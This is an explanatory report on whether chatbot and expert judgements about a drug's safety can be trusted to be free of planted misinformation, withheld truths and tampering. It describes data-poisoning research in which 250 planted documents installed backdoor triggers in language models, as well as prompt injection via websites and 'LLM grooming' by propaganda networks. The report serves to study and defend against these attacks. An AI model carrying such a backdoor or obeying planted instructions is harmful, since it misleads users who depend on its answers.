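# Can You Trust an AI's or an Expert's Judgement to Be Free of Misinformation and Tampering?

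## What it means for a judgement to be free of misinformation and tampering

Most people take most medical, legal or technical questions to someone or something better placed to answer, and act on the reply without being able to redo the work behind it. In this report, the user is the person who asks, and the reasoner is the doctor, engineer or AI system that turns information into a judgement. Philosophers study this dependence as a problem about testimony and expertise, while computer security researchers study attackers who corrupt data and software. Chatbots are now a subject for both fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

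Suppose a patient's doctor offers her a new drug for high blood pressure. She has heard that it may harm the liver, so she asks both the doctor and a chatbot whether it is safe, and both say yes. That answer can be true or false only if "safe" has a fixed meaning. Here it means that the drug causes serious liver injury in fewer than one patient in 1,000. The patient cannot run a trial, and she would struggle to read the report of one.

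### The path from the world to the patient

The path starts with events, in this case what happens in the livers of people who take the drug. Some of those events leave records, and some of the records become published sources. Nobody reads everything, so the doctor and the chatbot each work from a selection. Each then forms a judgement and reports it. The report can differ from the judgement, since a doctor with private doubts about a drug can still tell his patient that it is fine.

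| Stage | For the doctor | For the chatbot | How someone could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and records | Trial data, reports of side effects | The same | Drop the liver injuries from the trial data, or invent patients |
| Published sources | Journals, guidelines, the drug's leaflet | The same, plus web pages and forums | Publish a false study, or leave an unwelcome one in a drawer |
| Selection | Reading, colleagues, sales visits | Training text, search results, stored memory | Push favourable pages up the rankings, or block the others |
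| Reasoner | The doctor's trained judgement | The model and its instructions | Bribe or threaten the doctor; retrain the model or slip it new instructions |
| Report | What he tells her | The text on her screen | Forbid any mention of the side effect, or delete the warning |

Someone can introduce a falsehood or withhold a truth at any of the five stages, and the patient sees only the last. Good reasoning at a later stage may not correct the problem. For example, if a respected journal publishes a false study, an honest doctor and a sound model may both repeat its findings to her.

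### How the chatbot and the doctor arrive at an answer

The chatbot's side of the path begins months or years before she types her question, when its developers collect and filter text from across the internet and train a model on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when the model makes mistakes, training adjusts its "weights", the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. The model retains what it learned about the drug as a pattern spread across those weights, with no label to show whether it came from a trial report, an advertisement or a forum post. Developers then train the model further by rewarding the kind of outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. In mathematics and coding, they can reward answers that prove correct. Answers about liver injury can seldom be tested so quickly, so the way the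 model answers such questions probably depends more on what people liked.

The patient uses a system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with a chat window, web access and other components. Each component adds an input, such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before her question and that she usually does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with such a text, which supplies current information and encourages the model to discuss topics factually and objectively. Anthropic publishes one version of the core text, which some chats use when web search is off, so a patient whose chatbot searches the web cannot assume that the published version applies. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that the published prompts also omit the descriptions of the model's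 tools, a list of which he obtained by asking Claude.

When the system searches the web, it may not use the patient's own words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner a short query about CCR8 immunotherapy and, after looking at the results, send a narrower one about a single compound. The patient's "is it safe?" could likewise become a search for "safety" or for "liver injury", and each would bring different pages to the top. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

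Memory is another input. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it may use them to word a web search. A remark she made last spring about hating pills could affect today's answer. ChatGPT may list these personal sources below its answer, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

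Some of these inputs carry instructions, which can conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from the company, from developers who build on its models, and from users. OpenAI also pledges never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not cover a health chatbot that another firm builds on the same model, and explicit instructions can override the default of truthfulness. The ranking also does not always hold in practice. The rulebook, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists among its risks a model that wrongly follows malicious instructions hidden in a website.

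The doctor's judgement forms in much the same way. Medical school and years under senior colleagues correspond roughly to the model's training. He has probably read a guideline on this drug, written by people who read the trials so that he would not have to, and perhaps a journal abstract. A friend in the liver clinic may have mentioned two bad cases, and a sales representative may have left a brochure. He also has her blood tests and his memory of earlier patients, which the chatbot lacks unless someone supplies them. He could not list everything that went into his "yes".

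### Misinformation, tampering and ordinary mistakes

Researchers disagree about what misinformation is. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, found definitions ranging from information that is "unambiguously false" to information that is true but misleading, or that shows any evidence of manipulation. They argue that the field has no reliable method for establishing that a claim is false and relies instead on scientific consensus, which can change, or on fact-checkers, who often disagree.

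The broad definition of misinformation is the useful one for the patient, because it covers any false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A brochure that truthfully reported no liver injuries in the first two weeks of use would mislead her as badly as a lie if the injuries took three months to appear. Uscinski and colleagues' complaint still applies to her, though, since a web page that contradicts the current guideline may be misinformation, or it may be the first report of a harm that is not yet in the guideline.

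The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the standard computer-security definition of *tampering*: an intentional but unauthorized act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. The word "unauthorized" makes this too narrow for the patient. A company that sells drugs and runs a health chatbot could instruct the chatbot to play down side effects, and it would have full authority to do so because the software is its own. To cover her case, tampering has to mean deliberate interference with a reasoner's inputs, workings or report by anyone, including its owner.

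Even so, "interference" can't include all deliberate influence, because developers routinely shape models on purpose and medical schools do the same to students. Making either of them call the drug safe whatever the trials show is clearly tampering, but teaching them to weigh trial evidence is not. Reasonable people will disagree about whether an instruction to keep answers reassuring counts as tampering.

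Many false answers involve no tampering. Suppose 3,000 people took the drug in an honest trial and none suffered serious liver injury. If the true rate were one in 1,000, which just fails the standard, the chance of seeing no cases would still be about 5% (0.999^3,000). The doctor who reads this trial has good reason to call the drug safe. If the true rate is one in 1,000, his judgement is false, although nobody tampered with it. The trial report need not contain misinformation either, provided its authors stated how large a risk the trial could have missed.

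Unlike an honest doctor, a chatbot may describe a trial that never took place, complete with authors and a journal. This is usually called "hallucination", and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts agreed that AI systems could not yet produce text free of it with very high reliability. Hallucination isn't tampering, because nobody planted the imaginary trial. Ordinary bias is a lean in one direction that no one designed. The doctor may remember the patients who did well on the drug better than those who quietly stopped taking it, and the model may have learned from text in which enthusiastic articles outnumber disappointing ones. If the manufacturer paid for the enthusiastic articles in order to produce that lean, it is tampering.

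These failures can look identical to the patient, and a wrong "yes" is equally dangerous to her either way. The distinction still matters because no one is hiding an honest mistake from her, whereas a tamperer who knows how she checks her answers can prepare for the check.

An answer can also be true despite tampering. Suppose the manufacturer pays the doctor to tell everyone the drug is safe, and it is in fact safe. The patient comes to no harm, but the doctor would have told her the same thing if the drug destroyed livers, so his answer gives her no information about whether it is safe. From her point of view, the answer is true only by luck, and his next answer may be false.

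### Experts, trust and reliance

The paid doctor is still an expert. In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann defines an expert in a field as someone who has more evidence about it than most people at the time, reasons from that evidence better than they do, and is competent enough as a result. The last condition is an absolute standard. The phrenologist Franz Gall never met it, however much he knew about skulls, because no one can read personality from the shape of a head.

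The requirement of reasoning explains why someone who passes on correct answers second-hand is not thereby an expert. Grundmann imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but relays the replies of a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are almost always right, but he is not an expert. A chatbot that only repeats the drug's leaflet is in the same position, while one that can weigh two conflicting trials has a better claim to expertise. The strength of that claim is disputed. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis in philosophy, DuVall (2026) argues that a language model can count as a credible expert under limited conditions, but that a belief is not justified if it is formed merely on the model's word, as one might take a neighbour's word that a road is closed.

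An expert does not always give an expert judgement. Grundmann points out that vested interests or bias can shape a particular judgement by a real expert. A patient who looks up her doctor's qualifications learns something about the doctor, but much less about whether bias or vested interests shaped the doctor's "yes" today.

The patient's attitude to her doctor also differs from her attitude to the chatbot. To rely on something is to plan on its happening. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports a well-known test from Annette Baier. It is fitting to feel betrayed when trust fails, but only disappointed when reliance fails, as when an alarm clock breaks. By that test, the patient trusts her doctor and relies on the chatbot, although she might well feel betrayed by the company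 behind it. Other philosophers think trust is just reliance when the risk seems low, and for them the contrast largely disappears.

This contrast matters for tampering because trust involves counting on a person to be both competent and willing. Evidence of the doctor's skill doesn't settle whether the doctor is willing. With the chatbot, the patient has to count on the willingness of the people who train it, instruct it and supply its sources, most of whom she could not name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the person trusted really is trustworthy. Good evidence of both competence and willingness can still mislead the patient, so her trust can be justified without being well-grounded.

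### Proof and evidence

Call an answer clean if no misinformation shaped it, no one kept a relevant truth out of it, and no one interfered with the reasoner. Proof that an answer is clean would have to exclude every kind of corruption at every stage of the path. Evidence does something more modest, which is to make a clean answer more probable than it was before. The likelihood ratio measures how much more. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds one held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

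odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented figures, 80 of every 100 answers the chatbot gives about drugs are clean and 20 are corrupt, so the odds of a clean answer are 4:1. The patient opens the source the chatbot cited and finds that it exists and supports the answer. If 90% of clean answers and 30% of corrupt ones pass this check, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, and the odds rise to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. Counting gives the same result, since 72 clean answers and 6 corrupt ones pass, and 72 out of 78 is about 92%.

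If the source had not existed or had not supported the answer, the ratio would have been 10 divided by 70, or one seventh. The odds would have dropped to 4 to 7, a probability of about 36% that the answer is clean. A failed check changes her estimate more than a passed one, but it isn't proof either, since 8 of the 22 answers that fail are clean.

How much the check helps depends on the 30%, the share of corrupt answers that pass it. If a tamperer expects her to open the source and has put up a page that supports the false answer, corrupt answers may pass as often as clean ones. The ratio is then 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds. Likewise, the paid doctor's "yes" isn't evidence about the drug, because he would say it in either case. At the opposite extreme, a proof would reduce the 30% to zero, so a single pass would settle the matter.

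## False information planted where AI systems and experts will find it

A false claim about the patient's blood-pressure drug can get into her chatbot's answer from the model's training text or from a web page that the system retrieves after she asks. A page that turns up in searches this week may also end up in the training text of next year's model.

### How long a falsehood lasts, and whether the user can see it

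If a model learned a claim in training, taking down the original page doesn't change the model's weights, so the chatbot may keep repeating the claim until the developers correct the model with further training or replace it. The patient also has no page to inspect.

Through search, a new page can affect answers sooner, sometimes within days. Its influence also ends sooner, when the page disappears or the search engine stops ranking it, unless copies survive elsewhere. The chatbot usually lists the pages it retrieved, so the patient can open them. She still can't be sure that a listed page is the source of the claim, since a model can produce a claim from its weights and cite a page that happens to agree.

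Someone who plants a falsehood for an AI to find through search can check whether it worked by typing in the patient's question. To get the falsehood into a model's training data, he has to put his text online before the developers collect it, then wait for the new model, and the developers may have filtered the text out.

### Bixonimania, a disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web turns into a chatbot's answer. In early 2024, she and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts, along with two reports on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. Chris Stokel-Walker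 reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026.

The team made the fraud easy to spot. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser", supposedly worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalled that the team wrote in the methods section that the entire paper and its 50 participants were made up. The team also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation as one source of funding. The disease's name was another clue because, as she told *Nature*, the ending "mania" is used in psychiatry and no real eye condition would have it.

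Chatbots repeated the invention within weeks. Clubic's *ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini ou Perplexity, ces IA ont toutes été piégées* dates the first case to 13 April 2024, when Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised users to see an ophthalmologist. On 27 April, Perplexity put its prevalence at one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition.

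These dates suggest that the falsehood first reached chatbots through web search. The first preprint went online in late April, so Copilot's answer of 13 April could have drawn only on the blog posts, which were about a month old. Developers need more than a month to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot may also have had no source, since a model asked about an unfamiliar "-mania" can make up a vague description. Gemini's mention of blue light is harder to explain that way, unless the question mentioned it first.

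Some of the chatbots' answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström began with symptoms alone, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She told Scientific American that bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and described long hours at a screen. A patient who had seen the word on a blog and asked about it could have received false confirmation at once, without going through those steps.

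Human researchers then repeated the falsehood in a journal. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes at a hospital in India. They reported that patients with more severe darkening spent more hours at screens. In discussing this finding, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM is the medical abbreviation for dark circles). Their reference list names the preprint's first author, the "lying loser", and gives its full title, which ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design". Anyone who had opened the preprint would be unlikely to cite it in earnest. Clubic suspects that the researchers took the reference from an AI tool without checking it, but nobody has shown this.

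The paper appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted it on 30 March 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, the journal acted only after *Nature* contacted it. The preprint server posted *Bixonimania* (2024), the fake study that Banchhor and colleagues cited, on 6 May 2024. It withdrew the study for "fabricated and non-authentic content" on 10 April 2026, a few days after the *Nature* feature. For those 23 months, a reader or a chatbot could find the study there without any warning from the server.

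Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* citation made the disease more credible to language models, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. She did not measure this, but related evidence is consistent with her view. Mahmud Omar, a physician and researcher at Harvard Medical School, tested 20 language models. According to Clubic, he found that they made mistakes noticeably more often when false material was formatted like a clinical document than when it looked like a social media post.

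According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, OpenAI replied that its current models give safer and more accurate health information than earlier ones, and Google replied that the answers came from older models. A later test gives this some support. About a month after the *Nature* feature, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania, and it answered that this was not a standard medical term and might be a typo or a joke. But that was one question to one chatbot, and Clubic reported that some other chatbots had still not corrected their answers after two years.

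The experiment was a demonstration rather than a controlled study. Its false information also had an advantage over most, because nobody else had ever written about bixonimania and so no true page contradicted it. A false claim about a real blood-pressure drug would have to compete with the drug's leaflet, trial reports and guideline.

### How much false text it takes to corrupt a model

Researchers long assumed that this competition protects large models. They measured planted text as a share of the training data, so an attacker would need more of it to poison a larger model, which trains on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The largest trained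 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 corrupt documents in the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The model was meant to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

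Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model was trained on. The same was true when they corrupted the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed in.

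None of this shows that 250 web pages could make a model call a harmful drug safe. No clean text competed with the planted text about the trigger phrase, just as none competed with the planted text about "bixonimania", so adding clean text did little to weaken the trigger's effect. Clean text about a real drug does contain the right answer, and more clean text usually contains it more often. An attacker may well need more documents to plant a false belief when more documents contradict it. A planted belief would also have to appear in answers to ordinary questions, where developers and users can notice it, whereas the gibberish stayed hidden until someone used the trigger.

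Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training text in a widely used dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to pass on medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, about 2,000 false articles among 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8% in a test on vaccines.

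That is a modest rise, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that it came in answers to adversarial prompts, which are questions chosen to draw out errors. The falsehoods made bad answers somewhat more common, whereas Souly and colleagues' models broke down completely when triggered. The smaller effect is closer to what a patient would face.

Alber and colleagues also found that the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests that researchers use to rate medical models. A good score is therefore almost no evidence that the training text was free of planted falsehoods.

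The team got better results by comparing the models' statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical entities. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review reports a precision of 81.3%, which means that about 19 of every 100 flagged statements were harmless. The method depends on what the database contains, so it would probably help least with a new drug whose side effects nobody has entered yet.

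### What audits of chatbots have found

Auditors test what chatbots tell users by asking about known falsehoods and scoring the answers. They usually don't know whether an error came from training or from search. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in August 2025, which The Decoder summarised. A year later it worked with the American broadcaster NPR on another, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published its own in the same month.

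| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in current news, put to ten chatbots | Chatbots repeated the claim in 35% of cases |
| NPR with NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters and failed less often than search engines |
| Full Fact, August 2026 | Fake content and false claims circulating online | Several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims |

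Chatbots may have improved between the first audit and the second, but we can't tell from these figures, because the auditors asked about different falsehoods and scored the answers differently. NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative in any way, so an answer could stop short of debunking the narrative and still not count as a failure. The quarter of answers that did not debunk the narrative therefore can't be compared with NewsGuard's 35% failure rate.

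The phrasing of a question can matter as much as its subject. Under its published method, NewsGuard presents each false claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Writing a false article on request is a different failure from misleading someone who is sincerely asking. The results for neutral questions matter most to the patient, but an overall percentage doesn't show them separately.

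Individual chatbots' scores in the 2025 audit ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's. All the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits a test of 30 prompts per chatbot, so a single answer would move a score by more than three percentage points. The large gap between Claude and Inflection probably reflects a real difference, but ChatGPT, at 40%, and Copilot, at 36.67%, differ by only one answer.

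The reported rate of false answers in 2025 was 35%, roughly double the rate a year earlier. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero because chatbots with live web search now attempted questions they used to decline. If the earlier rate was half of 35%, about a quarter of the answers chatbots actually gave in 2024 were false, compared with about a third in 2025. On that calculation, the answers did get worse, but much of the doubling came from questions that had previously gone unanswered. Perplexity is the exception, because it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

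NPR's comparison of chatbots with search engines is more useful for a user deciding where to ask. A search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page of results contained only false information. This standard is lenient, because a user may click on a false link even when a true one appears below it, but the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the narratives they appeared for.

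Google's spokesperson objected to NPR's method, arguing that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. On the first point, a summary that doesn't correct a false premise but includes a good link helps only readers who open the link. The second point is partly fair, because the audit doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter planted falsehoods. But it does estimate what happens when someone asks about one, as a patient might when checking a rumour.

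Google had already updated some of the failed answers, and the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. Repeating the audit with the same 30 questions will therefore give a better result, even if the systems haven't improved on other questions.

### Grooming the models or filling a gap

In the 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He had not, but six of the ten repeated the claim as fact. The Decoder traces the story to the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow. After Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

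NewsGuard and others believe the network exists largely to influence AI systems. Its sites republish huge amounts of propaganda but attract few human readers, which makes sense if they are meant for programs that collect text for training and search. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, named this practice "LLM grooming" in 2025. In March of that year, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

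Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation and found that only 5% of the answers repeated it, while 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references tended to appear in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little, a gap the researchers called a data void. They argued that chatbots cite the network when they find no better source, rather than because the volume of its content has changed the models.

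The choice of questions explains part of the gap between 5% and a third. NewsGuard selects claims that the network is known to have spread, often fabrications that few serious outlets have covered. Questions about broader topics lead a chatbot to many good sources. Both figures could therefore be accurate for the questions used.

The two sides also make different predictions. If the volume of propaganda trains models to accept it, falsehoods should appear even where good sources are plentiful. If the cause is a lack of good sources, falsehoods should fade once someone publishes a correction. The evidence so far favours a lack of sources as the main explanation, and bixonimania fits it well. But Full Fact found that several models gave misinformation even after its fact checks had appeared, so publishing corrections does not always work. Neither side's tests could isolate what a model had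 absorbed in training, because they examined the answers of finished products.

People can also create a void deliberately. Anyone who invents a quotation or a disease is, for a while, the only source on it. The Grosu story could have exploited a void and still have been an attempt to deceive chatbots. For the patient, the risk is highest in the first months after a drug's approval, when few independent pages discuss its effect on the liver and a false page would have little competition.

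The remedies differ as well. Blocking known propaganda sites answers the grooming account, though Copilot's move to VK shows how easily the same material returns from another address. Data voids call for quick publication by reliable sources, and for chatbots that point out when the only sources for a claim are poor ones. NPR recorded a good example. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than from audited data. (State media can also shape a model through its training data, which the next section takes up.)

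### False data in front of human experts

Doctors face a similar problem because they read studies' conclusions but seldom see the underlying data. On 22 May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, *The Lancet* published a study by Mehra and colleagues of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that patients who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often than those who did not. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was a co-author. Within three days, the World Health Organization had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

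*The Guardian* soon pointed out that the study counted 73 deaths in its Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the whole of Australia had recorded only 67. Surgisphere said it had assigned an Asian hospital to the wrong region. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking for the data. Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The other three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the retraction of a second Surgisphere study the same day.

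No outsider has ever confirmed that the records were real. The co-authors signed the study without access to the raw data, and the peer reviewers had not seen it either. A doctor who stopped prescribing hydroxychloroquine because of the study in *The Lancet* was relying on a respected journal, well-known cardiologists and a very large sample, all of which could exist without anyone having checked the records.

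Such a doctor may also have been right by luck. On 5 June, the day after the retraction, the British RECOVERY trial announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19.

The Surgisphere paper was exposed in 13 days, compared with nearly two years for bixonimania, probably because it drew more attention rather than because the fakery was worse. Researchers around the world had reason to scrutinise the paper because it had interrupted their trials, and they could compare its data with public death counts. A fake study of liver injury in people taking a new blood-pressure drug might not get that scrutiny.

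John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, has estimated how much false data reviewers miss when they see only a manuscript. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), he examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. He identified false data in 6 (2%) of the 373 trials for which he had only the manuscript, and in 67 (44%) of the 153 for which he also had a spreadsheet of individual patients' data. The signs included impossible values and blocks of numbers copied from one set of patients to another. He judged 40 of the 153 trials, and 3 of the 373, so badly corrupted that he called them "zombie" trials.

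Access to the spreadsheets doesn't explain the whole difference. The journal was more likely to ask for them when it already had concerns, including about trials from certain countries, so false data was probably more common in the 153 trials than in the other 373. The verdicts were also Carlisle's own, and few of the accused researchers have confessed. But selection would have to be extreme to explain a gap of 2% to 44%, and many of the 373 trials probably contained false data that he couldn't see. If the patient's doctor reads only the abstract of the drug's main trial, he has less information than Carlisle had for those 373.

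## True information that is kept back

Carlisle could find false data because he had the patients' records. If a manufacturer runs a trial, dislikes the result and publishes nothing, no editor sees the records, and doctors may never learn that the trial took place.

A withheld truth is true, relevant information that someone has kept from the reasoner or the user. It is harder to detect than a planted falsehood because every sentence the user reads can be true. Suppose the chatbot tells the patient that her drug lowered blood pressure in four trials, that the regulator approved it and that most people tolerate it well. Each statement will match its source if she checks, but none mentions the liver. A false statement may also conflict with another record, as Surgisphere's figure for Australian deaths conflicted with the national count, but an omission makes no claim that could conflict with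 one.

Any useful answer leaves out almost everything known about its subject, so a missing fact isn't suspicious in itself. Someone who leaves one out on purpose can say that it seemed minor or that there was no room.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

The patient may still reason that if the drug were destroying livers, it would be in the news. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He thinks it can be good if the person has what he calls coverage, meaning that someone in her community would have investigated the matter and reported the result, and the report would have reached her.

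In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) name five conditions in Goldberg's account. There must be a source that follows the subject, and it must be reliable at finding and reporting the relevant facts. Enough time must have passed for the news to travel. The person must have heard nothing, and she must be someone who would have taken the news in if it had come.

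Any of these could fail for the patient's drug. Doctors catch liver damage early only if they order blood tests. A doctor who sees a bad result may blame alcohol and report nothing. If the injuries take three months to appear and the drug has been on sale for two, no one has had time to notice them. A chatbot that answers without searching the web has no information from after its developers collected the training text.

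The likelihood ratio measures how strongly silence supports the conclusion that the drug is safe. Suppose the patient would have a 90% chance of knowing by now if the drug were harmful, and would hear no false alarm if it were safe. Silence is then certain if the drug is safe and has a 10% chance if it is harmful, so the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of safety. Now suppose someone is suppressing reports, and the 90% falls to 20%. The patient hears the same silence, but the ratio drops to 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, so the silence is almost no evidence of safety.

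Some philosophers hold that laypeople may trust experts only if they see the experts answer objections, including poor ones, because laypeople can't tell which objections are poor. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that people who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from an evasive one either. He relies instead on a version of Goldberg's inference: if the objection were any good, experts would have dealt with it, it would have changed their minds, and the public would have heard about the change.

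Levy accepts that this works only for news important enough to be widely reported. A layperson can't dismiss a video that gives a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because no newspaper would rush to report that experts had changed the date. The same limit applies to part of the patient's question. A drug that destroyed thousands of livers would make headlines. A revision of the injury rate from 0.8 to 1.1 per 1,000 probably would not, although it would make "safe" false by her standard.

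Levy also concedes that a person who has coverage and a person who wrongly believes she has it may notice no difference. He thinks we have to live with that, and that some censorship doesn't harm coverage as long as experts have considered the censored objections and judged them weak. But a user who worries about tampering wants to know whether the experts have seen everything, and in medicine they often haven't.

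### Five good trials, or five out of ten

The effect of hidden trials is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a useful drug succeeds in 80% of its trials and a useless one in 50%. Each favourable trial then has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 50, or 1.6. A doctor who starts with even odds and reads five favourable trials multiplies 1.6 by itself five times:

1.6^5 ≈ 10.5

The odds are now about 10.5 to 1 that the drug is useful, a probability of 91%. But suppose the manufacturer ran ten trials and left the five failures in a drawer. A failure has a 20% chance with a useful drug and a 50% chance with a useless one, a ratio of 0.4. The full record gives:

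1.6^5 × 0.4^5 ≈ 0.107

That is about 9 to 1 against the drug. The doctor's arithmetic was correct and the five reports he read were accurate, but he wrongly treated the five published trials as if they were all the trials.

A richer manufacturer can keep running trials until it has five successes. This takes ten trials on average for a useless drug and six or seven for a useful one, but both eventually reach five. A doctor who knew that the company worked this way, and who saw only the successes, would have no reason to move from even odds that the drug works.

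Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), knew that the agency's files included unpublished trials. Companies must tell the FDA about the trials they plan to use in seeking approval, and must later submit the results, even if they are unfavorable. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues searched the journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's files.

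| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published report would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) looked positive.

Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, but the average effect looked about a third larger in the journals than it was. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had turned them down, but doctors would have been misled to the same degree either way.

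In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged half of them positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals accurately reported only 7 of the 15 negative trials, though that was a far larger share than before. Reporting had improved, at least for this class of drug, but journals still overstated the drugs' effect, by about half as much as they had for the older ones.

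### Misleading people with other people's results

Even when every trial is published, a company can mislead doctors by sending them only the studies that suit it. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner called this selective sharing in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). Their example was the American tobacco industry, which sent doctors and journalists real studies that happened to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

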